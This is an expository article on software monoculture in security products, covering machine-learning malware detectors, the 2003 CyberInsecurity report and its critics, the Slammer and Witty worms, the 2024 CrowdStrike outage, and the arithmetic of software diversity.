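# Software monoculture and the evasion of widely deployed machine-learning detectors

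## Detectors, exploits and identical installations

A software monoculture is a population of computers that mostly run the same software and so share its flaws. The word comes from biology and farming, where one disease can wipe out a population of a single crop. Since 2003, when a group of security researchers published a report on the dominance of Microsoft's products, specialists have disagreed about how dangerous such uniformity is for computers and whether variety would be worth its cost.

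The disagreement extends to the software that protects computers. Vendors distribute identical copies of antivirus engines and phishing filters to millions of customers. Many of these products now use machine learning, in which a program learns from examples how to tell malicious content from harmless. An attacker can install the same copy as any customer and test attacks on it in private.

### Flaws, exploits and malware

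A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could use to harm a system. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen definitions, most of which cover weaknesses in procedures or controls as well as in code. An exploit is an input or program that uses a flaw in software to make it do something its owner did not intend, such as a document that takes control of the word processor that opens it. A patch is a correction from the software's maker that removes the flaw. The exploit still works against any machine that lacks the patch, though an administrator can sometimes block it sooner by switching off the faulty feature.

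Malware is software written to do harm. A 2013 NIST guide to malware distinguishes viruses from worms. A virus inserts copies of itself into other programs or files, and often spreads only when a user opens one of them. A worm is a complete program that copies itself from machine to machine, usually without anyone's help. Some worms spread by exploiting a vulnerability in a network service, so they can infect any reachable machine that runs the same unpatched service.

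Much malware does not need a software vulnerability. Someone mistakes an attachment for an invoice and opens it, and the computer runs it as designed. Phishing, in which a fraudulent message or web page tricks a person into giving up a password or bank details, may not involve malware at all. Patches do not help against this kind of deception, so NIST recommends antivirus software even on machines with almost no known vulnerabilities left.

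### Signatures and learned classifiers

A detector is a program that judges whether a file, page or message is malicious. The older way to build one is to collect signatures, which describe malicious items that analysts have already seen. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) explains that a signature is typically a pattern of bytes from a known piece of malware, and that a single match is enough for a verdict of "malicious". Vendors also keep allowlists, which identify known harmless files by their hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and with an ordinary hash, any change to the file changes the code.

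Signatures are quick and precise, but they can be written only after someone has seen the malware. Malware authors responded by producing large numbers of variants. *Machine Learning for Malware Detection*, a paper from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, describes hundreds of thousands of malicious samples arriving each day, at a time when a minor change to a file was enough to evade existing signatures. Analysts could not write rules by hand fast enough to keep up.

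A learned classifier measures properties that malicious files tend to have, which it learns from training, instead of looking for a known item. The vendor assembles a large number of files labelled "malicious" or "harmless", and software converts each file into features, which are measured properties expressed as numbers. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of data on more than 3.2 million files, describes each Windows program by 2,568 such numbers. They include the file's size, entries from its headers (the sections at the front that tell Windows how to load the program), counts of 76 kinds of telltale text, and facts about the publisher's digital signature, such as whether the publisher vouched for itself. A training algorithm then adjusts the classifier's internal parameters until its answers agree with the labels as well as possible.

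After training, the parameters stay fixed. For a new file with features *x*, the classifier computes a score *f*(*x*). The product labels the file "malicious" if this score is at least a threshold *t*, and "harmless" otherwise.

The calculation involves no understanding of what the program is for. Kaspersky gives the example of a training set in which every file over 10 megabytes happens to be malware. The classifier would learn to treat large files as malicious, and on real computers it would flag many large, harmless programs. Real training sets are better than that, but the score still depends on which features occurred together with malware in the examples.

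Commercial products combine the two methods and add heuristics, which are rules of thumb that experts write to catch suspicious characteristics. Vendors keep the details secret, so Ponte and colleagues inferred the usual arrangement from public descriptions. In their reconstruction, the product checks signatures first, which takes hundredths of a second. A classifier then examines the file without running it, which takes fractions of a second. If the classifier's score is below a lower threshold or above an upper one, the product does no further analysis. If the score is between the two, the product runs the file in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can monitor the file's behavior. This often takes several seconds, which is too long to do for every file.

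### False positives and false negatives

A false negative is a malicious item that the detector classifies as harmless, and a false positive is a harmless item that it classifies as malicious. Lowering the threshold *t* reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Signatures have no threshold to adjust, so when one causes false alarms, the vendor has to narrow or withdraw it.

False negatives occur even when dozens of antivirus products scan the same file. Joyce and colleagues used VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 such products, and collected 6,315 malicious files that none of the products had flagged at first. At least five unrelated products detected each of these files when the service scanned them again a month or more later. The method finds only misses that are later corrected, so a malicious file that every product still passed at the second scan would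 have entered the data as harmless.

A security company with millions of customers has good reason to fear false positives as well as such misses, because its product may automatically delete or quarantine files it classifies as malicious. Kaspersky says the false positive rate must be extremely low, since even one error in a million harmless files can have serious consequences. If a product had ten million users who each encountered ten new harmless files a day, that rate would produce a hundred false alarms daily.

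Copies of a detector with the same rules and settings give the same verdict on the same file. If they wrongly flag a file that is part of Windows, customers everywhere get the false alarm at once, whereas a hundred false alarms scattered among ten million people would be bearable. This happened on 21 April 2010, when an update from the antivirus maker McAfee misidentified a core Windows file as malware. The update had gone out to machines that fetched new definitions automatically. According to Microsoft's alert, computers that had quarantined the file could shut down, lose their network connection or crash.

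Such errors still occur. On 30 April 2026 Microsoft released an update for Defender, the antivirus program that comes with Windows, which flagged legitimate DigiCert root certificates as malware. Windows uses these certificates to check the identity of websites and software publishers. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, reports that some machines lost the certificates and that some organisations rebuilt whole systems, believing the infection was real. Microsoft had written the rule hurriedly to protect customers after attackers compromised other DigiCert certificates, and had made it too broad. *Security Software False Positives* (text/plain, 2026), a post on the personal blog of a Microsoft Defender employee, explains that overbroad rules are a common cause of false positives. The usual remedy is another update.

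Commercial pressure also prevents a vendor from answering every new evasion by making its detector flag more files. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) reports a March 2026 test in which the number of false alarms ranged from 2 for Kaspersky to 54 for Panda. The laboratory lowers a product's rating if it raises more than ten false alarms, since any vendor could reach a high detection rate by flagging files freely.

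### On the user's machine or on the vendor's

A client-side detector runs on the user's own machine, where anyone who installs it can examine it. A server-side detector runs on its operator's machines, so outsiders can only submit items and see the results. Many products use both. In its documentation for Defender, Microsoft lists a set of lightweight models on the client that reach a verdict within milliseconds, and larger models in the cloud, some of which read the full contents of a file and answer within seconds. According to Microsoft's guide to cloud protection, the client checks a file first and sends data about it to the cloud service only if it cannot reach a verdict. It sometimes then sends the file itself.

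Speed is one reason to keep the first verdict local. NIST recommends that antivirus software scan each file whenever a user downloads, opens or runs it, and few people would tolerate waiting for a distant server every time. Local verdicts also help protect privacy, because a detector that worked only on the vendor's servers would need information about everything its customers open. For some verdicts it would need the documents themselves, which a hospital or law firm might well refuse to hand over. A laptop also needs protection when it is offline, for instance when someone plugs in a memory stick.

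For these reasons, vendors often deliver the trained model to customers, and according to Kaspersky the product then makes its decisions autonomously. A classifier that never changes detects less and less, because malware authors change their methods and legitimate software companies keep releasing new kinds of program. Vendors therefore retrain their models and send them, together with new signatures, to every installation.

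### What counts as a monoculture

*Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) gives the definition of a monoculture that best suits this subject: an environment in which "the predominance of systems run apparently identical software components", whether for all of their services or only for some. The paper is the report of a workshop that Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University convened on 30 October 2007. The US Air Force was about to require that all its new desktop computers run virtually the same versions of an operating system and a set of applications, and it wanted to know how this would affect security.

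"Predominance" makes monoculture a matter of degree. The definition sets no threshold percentage, and neither do Schneider and Lala (2009), who speak of "a large fraction" of computers. An organisation in which nine machines in ten run the same system has most of the exposure of one in which all ten do. The phrase "apparently identical" is also useful, because two copies may differ in ways that nobody notices and still share the flaw that an attack exploits.

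Because a monoculture may cover some or all services, each layer of software has to be considered separately. Two offices may use different operating systems but the same web browser. Birman and Schneider count successful standards as monocultures, since programs from many makers implement the same interface and inherit its flaws. They also count the software that lets one physical machine host many virtual servers, because an attacker who breaks it gets all the servers running on it, however different they are.

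Antivirus software has layers of this kind, and the brand name can hide them. Of the 20 products in the false-alarm test, Avast, AVG and Norton made the same nine errors. Bitdefender, Total Defense and VIPRE shared a different four, and F-Secure and TotalAV shared nineteen. G Data made five errors, including three of Bitdefender's four, under the same detection names. AV-Comparatives notes that vendors license detection engines to one another, which is the likely explanation for these overlaps. It adds that two products with the same engine can behave differently because their makers choose different settings or add their own signatures, allowlists and cloud services. A customer who switches brands may therefore get a new detector, the same one under another name, or one that is only partly different.

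### Why uniformity arises

A software monoculture can arise without planning because software is expensive to write and costs almost nothing to copy, so a maker that sells one program to everyone can charge less than a maker that writes several. Birman and Schneider add that organisations benefit from using identical machines, which are easier to administer and patch. Staff who move between departments need less retraining, and spending on teaching people to use or manage the system benefits more of them. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), an essay on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's blog, notes that running two operating systems would not require twice the money and expertise, because some of the knowledge overlaps, but that an organisation with one configuration still enjoys considerable economies of scale.

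Compatibility also encourages monoculture. People want to exchange files and run the same programs as their colleagues, so each new user of a system gives the next buyer another reason to choose it. Birman and Schneider distinguish monocultures that a purchasing department creates on purpose from those that form around a successful standard without anyone deciding to create them.

The need for training data encourages uniformity among detectors. Training a good classifier requires a large, recent set of labelled files. Joyce and colleagues observe that big security companies collect theirs from software already on customers' machines, while an independent researcher may be unable to afford a commercial supply. A vendor with many customers therefore sees more malware, which helps it train a better detector. For a company without such a supply, licensing another company's engine is an obvious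 choice.

NIST advises organisations to manage antivirus software centrally, with administrators who test each update and distribute it to every machine. It sees some merit in using two different products, because one vendor may have a signature for a new threat hours before the other. But two products on the same computer are likely to interfere with each other, so NIST suggests putting them on separate machines, such as the outer and inner mail servers. It also warns that using two products adds administration, training, hardware and software costs. A vendor that gave each customer a different detector would have similar extra costs, since it would have to check every version for false positives before release.

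Automatic updates can spread a detector's faults to many machines, but they can also spread the corrections. In November 2025 a faulty Defender update produced false alarms across York University in Canada, and may have stopped webcams from working (York University, 2025). Microsoft corrected the fault in a later update, which most of the university's computers should have received automatically within about two days. With a different detector on each machine, the fault would have reached fewer people, but the university would have had many more programs to maintain.

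Customers who run the same word processor or operating system share its flaws and its repairs. Customers who run the same detector also share its decisions about which files are harmless. In 2019 researchers found simple changes that led Cylance's antivirus product to pass most of the malicious files they tried, as the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) records.

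## The case against software monoculture

Much of the debate about software monoculture goes back to *CyberInsecurity*, a report that seven security specialists published on 24 September 2003 (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). The report cited figures showing that Microsoft Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Banking, power supply and air traffic control had come to depend on networked computers, so the specialists argued that the dominance of one system endangered whole societies as well as its own users.

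### The argument in steps

Much of the report concerns Microsoft's business practices. The argument about monoculture does not depend on them, and it runs as follows:

1. All complex software has flaws, because nobody can understand the whole of a complex system or foresee every way of attacking it.
2. Machines that run identical software have identical flaws.
3. An attack that works on one of these machines therefore works on every other one it can reach.
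4. Spare machines protect against random faults, but spares with the same flaw fall to the same attack.
5. Only a mixture of different systems can therefore limit the loss.

Few people dispute that complex software has flaws. Geer and colleagues also claimed that Microsoft's products should have 15 to 35 times as many flaws as competing systems. They squared estimates that Microsoft's operating systems contained four to six times as much code, using a rule of thumb that complexity grows with the square of code volume, and assumed that flaws increase in proportion to complexity. The figure is therefore an extrapolation, not a count of flaws. The case against monoculture doesn't depend on this figure, because it requires only that each product has some flaw that an attacker can find.

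A single attack works on all identical machines only until they are patched, and the report argues that patches were not keeping up. Microsoft had issued 39 by mid-September 2003, about one every six days. Many home users did not understand them, and operators of critical systems would not install them without long testing. As a result, many computers still had flaws that available patches would have fixed.

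Redundancy means keeping spare machines, while diversification means running different kinds of system so that one attack cannot disable them all. Suppose a hospital keeps a second server in case the first breaks down. If each server fails at random on one day in a hundred, and the failures are unrelated, both are down on one day in ten thousand. But an attack on their shared operating system disables both at once, and adding more identical servers would not help.

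The conclusion is the most disputable step because of the word "only". It would be wrong if another measure, such as blocking hostile traffic or distributing updates more cautiously, could limit the loss among identical machines.

Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should exceed 50% of the installed base in a critical industry or in government. They also wanted Microsoft to publish the interfaces of its main components, so that customers could replace them with other companies' products. They saw little value in splitting Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company, because that would leave customers with two monopolies.

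### Unique assets and cascade failure

Geer (2003) restated the argument later that year in *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, a short magazine article printed beside a reply by Dave Aucsmith on the costs of diversity. Geer argues that only two kinds of computer risk matter to a nation. One is a successful attack on something unique and essential, such as the GPS satellites or Fedwire, a payment system run by the US central bank. The other is cascade failure, which spreads because each compromised machine attacks others like it. Geer compares this to an epidemic, in which each infected person becomes infectious.

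These risks call for different defences. A government knows where its unique assets are and can pay for backups and several layers of protection for each. It cannot do this for every home and office computer, and most owners of those computers know little about security. Uniformity also helps attacks spread among these computers, because a worm does not have to identify the type of machine it has reached and only has to find the next one.

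Geer's classification leaves out an important case, in which identical machines fail together without harming one another, for instance because they all received the same defective file. Both this and a cascade through identical machines are correlated failures, meaning that many systems fail together because they share a cause. *How to build a sovereign network?* (2025) studies correlated failures for network operators, who tend to buy their equipment from only one or two makers. It uses the term "manufacturer failure" for the simultaneous loss of all components from one maker, whether through a design flaw, a security vulnerability or a government ban.

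The difference affects the choice of defence. Cutting the connections between machines can stop a cascade, but it does not help machines that have already received the same bad update.

### Publication and reception

The report was easy to attack because of its publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association whose members included Microsoft's competitors Sun and Oracle. The CCIA had supported the antitrust cases against Microsoft, and Ward (2003), in *Microsoft Monopoly Puts Computing at Risk*, calls it "a long-time Microsoft nemesis". It also wrote an introduction to the report, in which it accused Microsoft of making its software complex in order to shut out competitors illegally. According to Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* (2003), Geer said that the seven authors had received no outside funding, and the CCIA's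 president said that the association had no role in the content. Americans for Technology Leadership, a lobby group that counted Microsoft among its founding members, condemned the report as a "shameless" campaign to enrich a few large companies.

Geer was chief technology officer of @stake, a security consultancy that had Microsoft as a client. On 25 September, the day after publication, @stake announced that he had not worked there since 23 September. HeraldNet's *Critic of Microsoft software loses his job* (2003) reports that the company would not say whether he had resigned. An unnamed @stake official told Computerworld that the company had fired him out of respect for its clients, not because of the report's content. @stake and Microsoft both denied that Microsoft had played any part.

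Geer was not convinced. In an interview, *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal* (Fisher, 2003), he pointed out that he had introduced himself to reporters as an @stake employee on the day of publication. He also said that all nine academics he had asked to sign the report declined because it was "too hot for their position". Avi Rubin of Johns Hopkins University, whom Geer had approached, gave Fisher other reasons for not taking part, but was appalled by the dismissal.

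The two sides agreed on some points. @stake's director of research told Computerworld that the company accepted the report's basic premise about diversity, though he found the report one-sided. Perry Metzger, one of the report's seven authors, said at the press conference that the problem would be the same if every machine ran Apple's Mac OS X. In March 2006 Microsoft announced that its next version of Windows would scramble parts of its code to hinder worms. Naraine (2006) reports in *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* that this gave Geer a sense of "total vindication".

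### A million machines

Software diversity does not reduce the average loss if every product is equally likely to have a fatal flaw, meaning one that takes down every machine running that product. Suppose an organisation has one million machines, and each product has a 10% chance per year of such a flaw. If all the machines run one product, the expected loss is 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000 machines a year. If ten products run on 100,000 machines each, the expected loss is 10 × 0.1 × 100,000, which is also 100,000.

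Software diversity changes the size and frequency of an organisation's losses. With one product, the organisation loses all its machines in one year out of ten and none in the other nine. With ten products that fail independently, the chance of losing all of them in a given year is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. The chance of losing some is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, but the loss is usually only a tenth or a fifth of the machines. The chance of losing half or more is about 0.16%.

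Whether this is a good exchange depends on how harm grows with the number of machines lost. If losing a million machines were exactly ten times as bad as losing 100,000, the two arrangements would cause equal harm on average, and the organisation might as well choose the cheaper one. Geer and colleagues were concerned with what still works after a wholesale failure. A bank that loses a tenth of its computers can move work to the others, but not if it loses them all. If harm grew with the square of the number of machines lost, the single product would cause about five times as much expected harm as the ten.

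The same arithmetic casts doubt on the proposed 50% limit, which the report said "would moot monoculture risk". Splitting the machines evenly between two independent products cuts the chance of losing all of them from 10% to 1%, but raises the chance of losing at least half from 10% to 19%. An organisation that cannot function with only half its machines would be worse off than under a monoculture.

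The calculation so far assumes that the products have no flaws in common, but in practice they may contain the same borrowed code or follow the same faulty standard. Let *c* be the yearly chance of a fatal flaw common to all ten products, and *q* the chance that a given product has a fatal flaw of its own. Each product's total risk stays at 10% if 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*) = 0.1. The chance of losing everything is then *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*¹⁰, which is almost exactly *c*.

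| Arrangement | Expected yearly loss | Chance of losing everything | Chance of losing something |
|---|---|---|---|
| One product | 100,000 | 10% | 10% |
| Ten products, no shared flaws | 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |
| Ten products, *c* = 1% | 100,000 | 1% | 62% |
| Ten products, *c* = 5% | 100,000 | 5% | 45% |

Even a 1% chance of a shared flaw makes total loss a hundred million times as likely as it would be if the products failed independently. Adding more products does not help if they have the same flaw. Diversity still reduces the chance of total loss from 10% to 1% in this case, which is valuable, but full independence would reduce it to one in ten billion.

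Experiments on N-version programming suggest that separately written programs do fail together. In this method, several teams write the same program independently and the versions vote on each answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a missile-defence program, written by programmers at two universities, on a million random tests. The versions were very reliable individually, but more than one failed on the same test substantially more often than if their failures had been independent.

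In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI coding agents. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of the million tests, while about 115 such tests would be expected if the versions failed independently. Many of the joint failures occurred because different agents misread the same difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

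Majority voting still cut failures to about a third, from an average of 387 tests for a single version to 131 for a group of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 had no failures. If the versions had failed independently, however, the average group would have failed fewer than one of the million tests. Diversity may help even less with security, because these tests were random, whereas an attacker can search for inputs that defeat several versions at once.

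The 10% figure is also a simplification, since a product's popularity affects its risk. *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (Geer, Jardine and Leverett, 2020) treats risk as the chance of an attack, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and the damage if it does. Popular products attract more attacks. One model cited in the paper predicts that rational malware authors would ignore Apple's computers until Apple had at least a sixth of the market. If small products escape attention like this, ten of them could have a lower expected loss than one large one.

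But Geer, Jardine and Leverett concede that large suppliers, including antivirus companies, often protect their customers better. If each of ten small suppliers had a 15% yearly chance of a fatal flaw because it could afford less security work, the expected loss would rise to 150,000 machines.

Real software markets are much less diverse than a market split equally among ten products. In *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security*, Hernandez-Castro and Rossman (2018) use a measure from ecology called the effective number of species, *D* = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*), where *pᵢ* is the market share of product *i*. Ten equally common products give a *D* of ten. For desktop operating systems in June 2013, when Windows had 91.5% of the market, *D* was about 1.4. Counting every version of Windows, Mac OS and Linux separately raises it to about 4, but Hernandez-Castro and Rossman think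 the lower figure is closer to the truth because the versions share millions of lines of code. For the operating systems of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, *D* was only about 1.3, although the dominant system was free and open-source.

### The Slammer worm

Cascades occurred before Windows became dominant. *With Microscope and Tweezers* analyses a program that attacked the internet in November 1988, when the network linked about 60,000 computers. The program broke into machines running Berkeley Unix or systems derived from it, and tried to spread from each machine to others.

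Geer and colleagues had a more recent example in the Slammer worm, which began to spread on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) report in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that it exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software, for which a patch had been available since the previous July. The worm fitted into a single network packet. Each infected machine sent copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies.

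The number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines, and it infected at least 75,000 in total. It carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic overloaded networks, causing flights to be cancelled and cash machines to fail. Many sites began blocking the traffic within an hour, but by then almost every vulnerable machine was infected.

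Slammer is good evidence that one attack can take over a large population of identical machines, but weaker evidence about Windows itself. The 2003 report says that Slammer and an earlier worm, Nimda, "attacked millions of Windows-based computers", but the measured number of Slammer infections is far lower. Most Windows machines did not run the vulnerable database software. The relevant monoculture was in that software, so a rule about operating systems would have addressed it only indirectly.

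The worm also affected machines without the flaw, because infected neighbours used up their network capacity. An organisation with a mix of systems would have kept some machines free of the worm but might still have lost its connection to the internet.

Diversity would also have slowed Slammer. When a worm picks addresses at random, its early growth rate is proportional to the share of addresses that belong to vulnerable machines. With a tenth as many vulnerable machines, Slammer would have doubled about every 85 seconds instead of every 8.5, which is still too fast for people to respond. Moore and colleagues warned that a similar worm could infect a population of only 20,000 machines in under an hour.

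### The Witty worm

The Witty worm bore out this warning fourteen months later. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, estimate that it infected no more than 12,000 machines, most of them within 45 minutes. All ran security products from one company, Internet Security Systems (ISS).

The products were firewalls, which inspect network traffic to block attacks. The flaw was in the code that examined messages from a chat service, so a machine could be infected when its firewall inspected a hostile message. ISS disclosed the flaw and released corrected software on 18 March 2004, and the worm appeared the next evening. It overwrote random parts of each machine's hard disk, and within twelve hours half of the infected machines had stopped sending traffic, mainly because of this damage.

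The Witty worm infected 110 machines in its first ten seconds. Shannon and Moore concluded that its author had started from a prepared list of targets or from machines already compromised, though Errata Security's *The (wrong) theory* (2014) disputes this.

The victims had bought security products, as experts recommend, and the worm got in through them. ISS was much smaller than Microsoft and had no monopoly. Its small customer base limited the total damage, as the argument for diversity predicts, but a customer with an unpatched ISS firewall was as exposed to the worm as if everyone had used the same product.

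### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, Windows computers around the world crashed after CrowdStrike, an American security company, distributed a faulty update to its Falcon product. CrowdStrike said in *To Our Customers and Partners* that the crashes were not a cyberattack and that Mac and Linux machines were unaffected.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between Falcon's program on each machine and the small files of rules it regularly receives for recognising suspicious behaviour. In February 2024 the company introduced a new type of rule with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm at first, because the early rules accepted anything in the last field. On 19 July a new rule required the program to check a 21st value, so the program read past the end of its list in memory and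 crashed. Windows crashed with it because Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

CrowdStrike had checked the file with an automatic validator, but the validator also assumed there would be 21 values. According to CrowdStrike, the rules in the file are separate from Falcon's machine-learning models, so the outage resulted from a software fault rather than a classifier's wrong verdict.

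Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was still large because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) cites estimates of $5.4 billion in losses for the Fortune 500 and up to $10 billion worldwide. By 29 July, about 99% of the Windows machines with Falcon were back online.

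The outage was a correlated failure with no attacker, and every machine received the file directly from CrowdStrike rather than from another machine. It fits neither of Geer's two classes, which he devised for attacks, but it supports much of his reasoning. A spare Linux server would have kept running, while a spare Windows server that had received the same file would have failed too.

The outage also shows that the danger depends on a product's share of the machines that a particular hospital or airline relies on, rather than its share of all computers. Geer and colleagues allowed for this by applying their 50% limit to each critical industry separately, but only for operating systems. Security products need similar attention. *Uncertainty in security* (2025) explains that Falcon has to be on many machines and have high-level access to them, and that CrowdStrike sometimes updates it more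 than once a day.

When a shared fault stops many copies of a program at once, their simultaneous restarts can delay recovery. On 12 June 2025 an error in the system that authorises requests to Google Cloud caused an outage of about seven hours across more than 40 regions. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) compares it to the CrowdStrike outage, because in both cases an update set off a fault in identical software in many places. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) adds that the affected programs then restarted all at once and overloaded the databases they relied on, which prolonged the outage for hours.

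In response, CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small group of machines first and to larger groups only if nothing goes wrong. It also lets customers choose when and where to install them. Had it done this in July 2024, it could have stopped the update after the first crashes. Staged delivery does not require different products, so to that extent the 2003 report was wrong to hold that only diversity can limit the loss. But it works only when a defect causes visible problems soon after installation. It would not have revealed the flaw that Slammer used, which did no harm until an attacker exploited it.

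## Objections to the case, and what diversity can deliver

An organisation can stage its updates without changing the software it runs. Running two different products costs much more, and cost was Dave Aucsmith's main objection in his reply to Geer, published in the same 2003 magazine feature, *Monoculture*.

### The cost of variety

Aucsmith wrote that companies standardise because it reduces what they spend on buying, operating and maintaining computers. Security is only one factor in that decision. Many companies also write programs for their own use, and if they ran several kinds of computer they would have to produce a version for each. Aucsmith pointed out that an airline standardises its aircraft to save money, even though one design defect could then ground its whole fleet.

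Geer had argued in his half of the feature that monocultures also have rising costs. A farmer who grows a single crop needs more and more fertiliser and pesticide, and Geer thought that uniform computers similarly take up more and more of their administrators' time. Neither writer gave figures, so the exchange does not show which arrangement is cheaper.

The airline comparison suits a company better than a country. If a defect grounds one airline's only type of aircraft, passengers can fly with airlines that use other types. A country could get similar protection if each company standardised on one product but not all companies chose the same one. No company would have to support two systems. But a company whose only product failed would still lose all its machines, and the need to exchange files pushes companies towards the same product.

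Aucsmith also answered Geer's biological analogy. Living things have varied defences but share much of their basic chemistry, because evolution settled on efficient ways of doing particular jobs. He thought computers were similar, with standard interfaces that let them work together but different antivirus programs and firewalls.

This answer depends on the defences staying different, so that malware written for a common operating system meets different antivirus programs in different offices. If most offices use the same detector, or several brands built on the same engine, malware that gets past it in one office will get past it in the others. Firewalls were already uniform enough in March 2004 for the Witty worm to enter thousands of machines through one company's products.

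In the ADTmag column *Questioning the Monoculture Argument*, the software developer Mike Gunderloy doubted that an IT department could protect eight different web servers and five different databases as well as one of each, because security specialists are scarce. He also doubted that popularity explained the worms of the time, since Apache ran more websites than Microsoft's web server and the mail program sendmail was more widespread than anything Microsoft made, yet neither had suffered similar worms. He blamed Microsoft's poor code and the number of skilled people who disliked the company. He was right that market share alone does not produce a worm, but the worm that attacked the internet in 1988 spread partly through sendmail.

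Bradner (2004), in *Just how is this news?*, called warnings about the dangers of monoculture "accurate but irrelevant". He thought buyers of personal computers could choose from at most three operating systems, and that companies would never abandon Microsoft in large enough numbers to matter. If they did, he expected attackers to turn to whatever replaced it. His pessimism was reasonable for desktop computers, but other markets have turned out more varied. Hernandez-Castro and Rossman calculated that phones and tablets had an effective number of 3.3 operating systems in June 2013, compared with 1.4 for desktops.

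Part of the cost has fallen since then. Writing N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as writing one, which largely confined the practice to safety-critical systems. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are experimenting with multiple versions again. The costs Aucsmith had in mind remain, because someone still has to test, patch and support every version, and staff have to learn how each one behaves.

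### How alike computers are

Bruce Schneier wrote the 2003 report with six co-authors. By 2010 he had doubts about its reasoning, and he explained them in an essay on his blog, Schneier on Security.

Schneier now thought that the comparison with a potato crop exaggerated how similar computers are. Two machines with the same operating system may have different antivirus programs, firewalls, settings and patches. His example was the Storm worm, which infected between one and ten million of more than a billion possible victims. The example is weaker than it looks, because Storm spread mainly through emails that tempted people to run it, and many of those who escaped may not have opened the attachment. Slammer spread without any action by users and reached almost every vulnerable machine. Even so, a firewall that blocked Slammer's traffic would have protected a machine with the same flaw.

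Many of the differences on Schneier's list are differences between security products. Like Aucsmith's answer, his argument loses force if those products become uniform.

Schneier also thought the report had underestimated how much expertise diversity requires. In his view, one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two configured by less expert administrators. This objection is serious for a small organisation with one or two administrators, but less so for a government or a large bank, which can afford specialists in both systems.

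His last objection was that two products provide very little diversity. South American farmers traditionally grew hundreds of varieties of potato, while a company might at best use two operating systems or buy routers from three makers. "Two is little better than one," he wrote. In the earlier example of a million machines, a second independent product cut the yearly chance of losing everything from 10% to 1%, but that calculation assumes that fatal flaws strike each product at random. A determined attacker can look for a flaw in the first product and then in the second. If each search costs $100,000, the second product raises the price of a complete attack to $200,000, which would not deter a wealthy government.

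Schneier still considered monoculture dangerous, but he concluded that protecting existing systems was more important than diversifying them. He also thought that some uniformity was unavoidable, because computers cannot communicate without shared standards for networking, web pages and documents.

### One way in

Many attackers do not need to take over every machine. Suppose a company's staff use two email programs, and a thief wants a document that any employee can open. A flaw in either program is enough, whereas if everyone used the same program, the thief would need a flaw in that one. Schneier made this point when he wrote that a network is roughly as secure as its weakest component.

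Birman and Schneider explain that one compromised machine can give an attacker access to many others, because organisations often group their computers into enclaves, in which machines trust one another more than they trust outsiders. For example, a file server may accept a request simply because it comes from a computer in the same office. An attacker who controls any machine in the enclave can exploit this trust, whatever software the others run. A mixed enclave has more kinds of flaw, so it gives the attacker more ways to take over the first machine.

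The remedy is to reduce trust by giving each user and program only the access it needs, as Birman and Schneider recommended, so that control of one computer does not give access to the rest. They admitted that nobody had a ready-made defence the Air Force could add to its existing networks.

Engineers can also design a system to tolerate one compromised machine. *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013) describes a service that runs on four servers that use a protocol to agree on each result. The service keeps working correctly if an attacker controls one server, but not two. If the servers are identical, an attacker who has found a new flaw can use it to break into one server and then another with little extra effort. If they run different operating systems, the attacker needs a second flaw, and the maker of the first system may patch the first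 flaw before the attacker finds it.

Diversity therefore helps most when an attacker has to defeat several systems to succeed. The four servers are well protected against an attacker who wants to stop the service or falsify its answers. They are less well protected against theft, because if each server holds a full copy of the data, a thief needs to break into only one.

### The advice to the Air Force

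The 2007 workshop on the Air Force's desktop computers had 18 speakers from universities and industry. In their report, Birman and Schneider distinguish three kinds of attack by who introduced the weakness.

| Kind of attack | Source of the weakness | Effect of a monoculture | Recommended defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | An administrator or user who chooses unsafe settings or installs unsafe software | Fewer weaknesses, because experts can prepare one configuration carefully | A fixed, locked-down configuration |
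| Technology | A software maker's programming or design error | One exploit works on every machine | Artificial diversity, and network monitoring to slow the spread |
| Trust | A designer who assumes that certain machines are trustworthy | Fewer different ways into an enclave | Less trust between machines |

Birman and Schneider believed that configuration attacks were the most common, because they were the easiest. When every computer has its own mix of software and settings, at least one is likely to have a mistake that lets an attacker in. Birman and Schneider therefore advised the Air Force to go ahead with its monoculture. They also urged it to move quickly from Windows XP to Windows Vista, which included a form of artificial diversity, and to press the makers of its other programs to add something similar.

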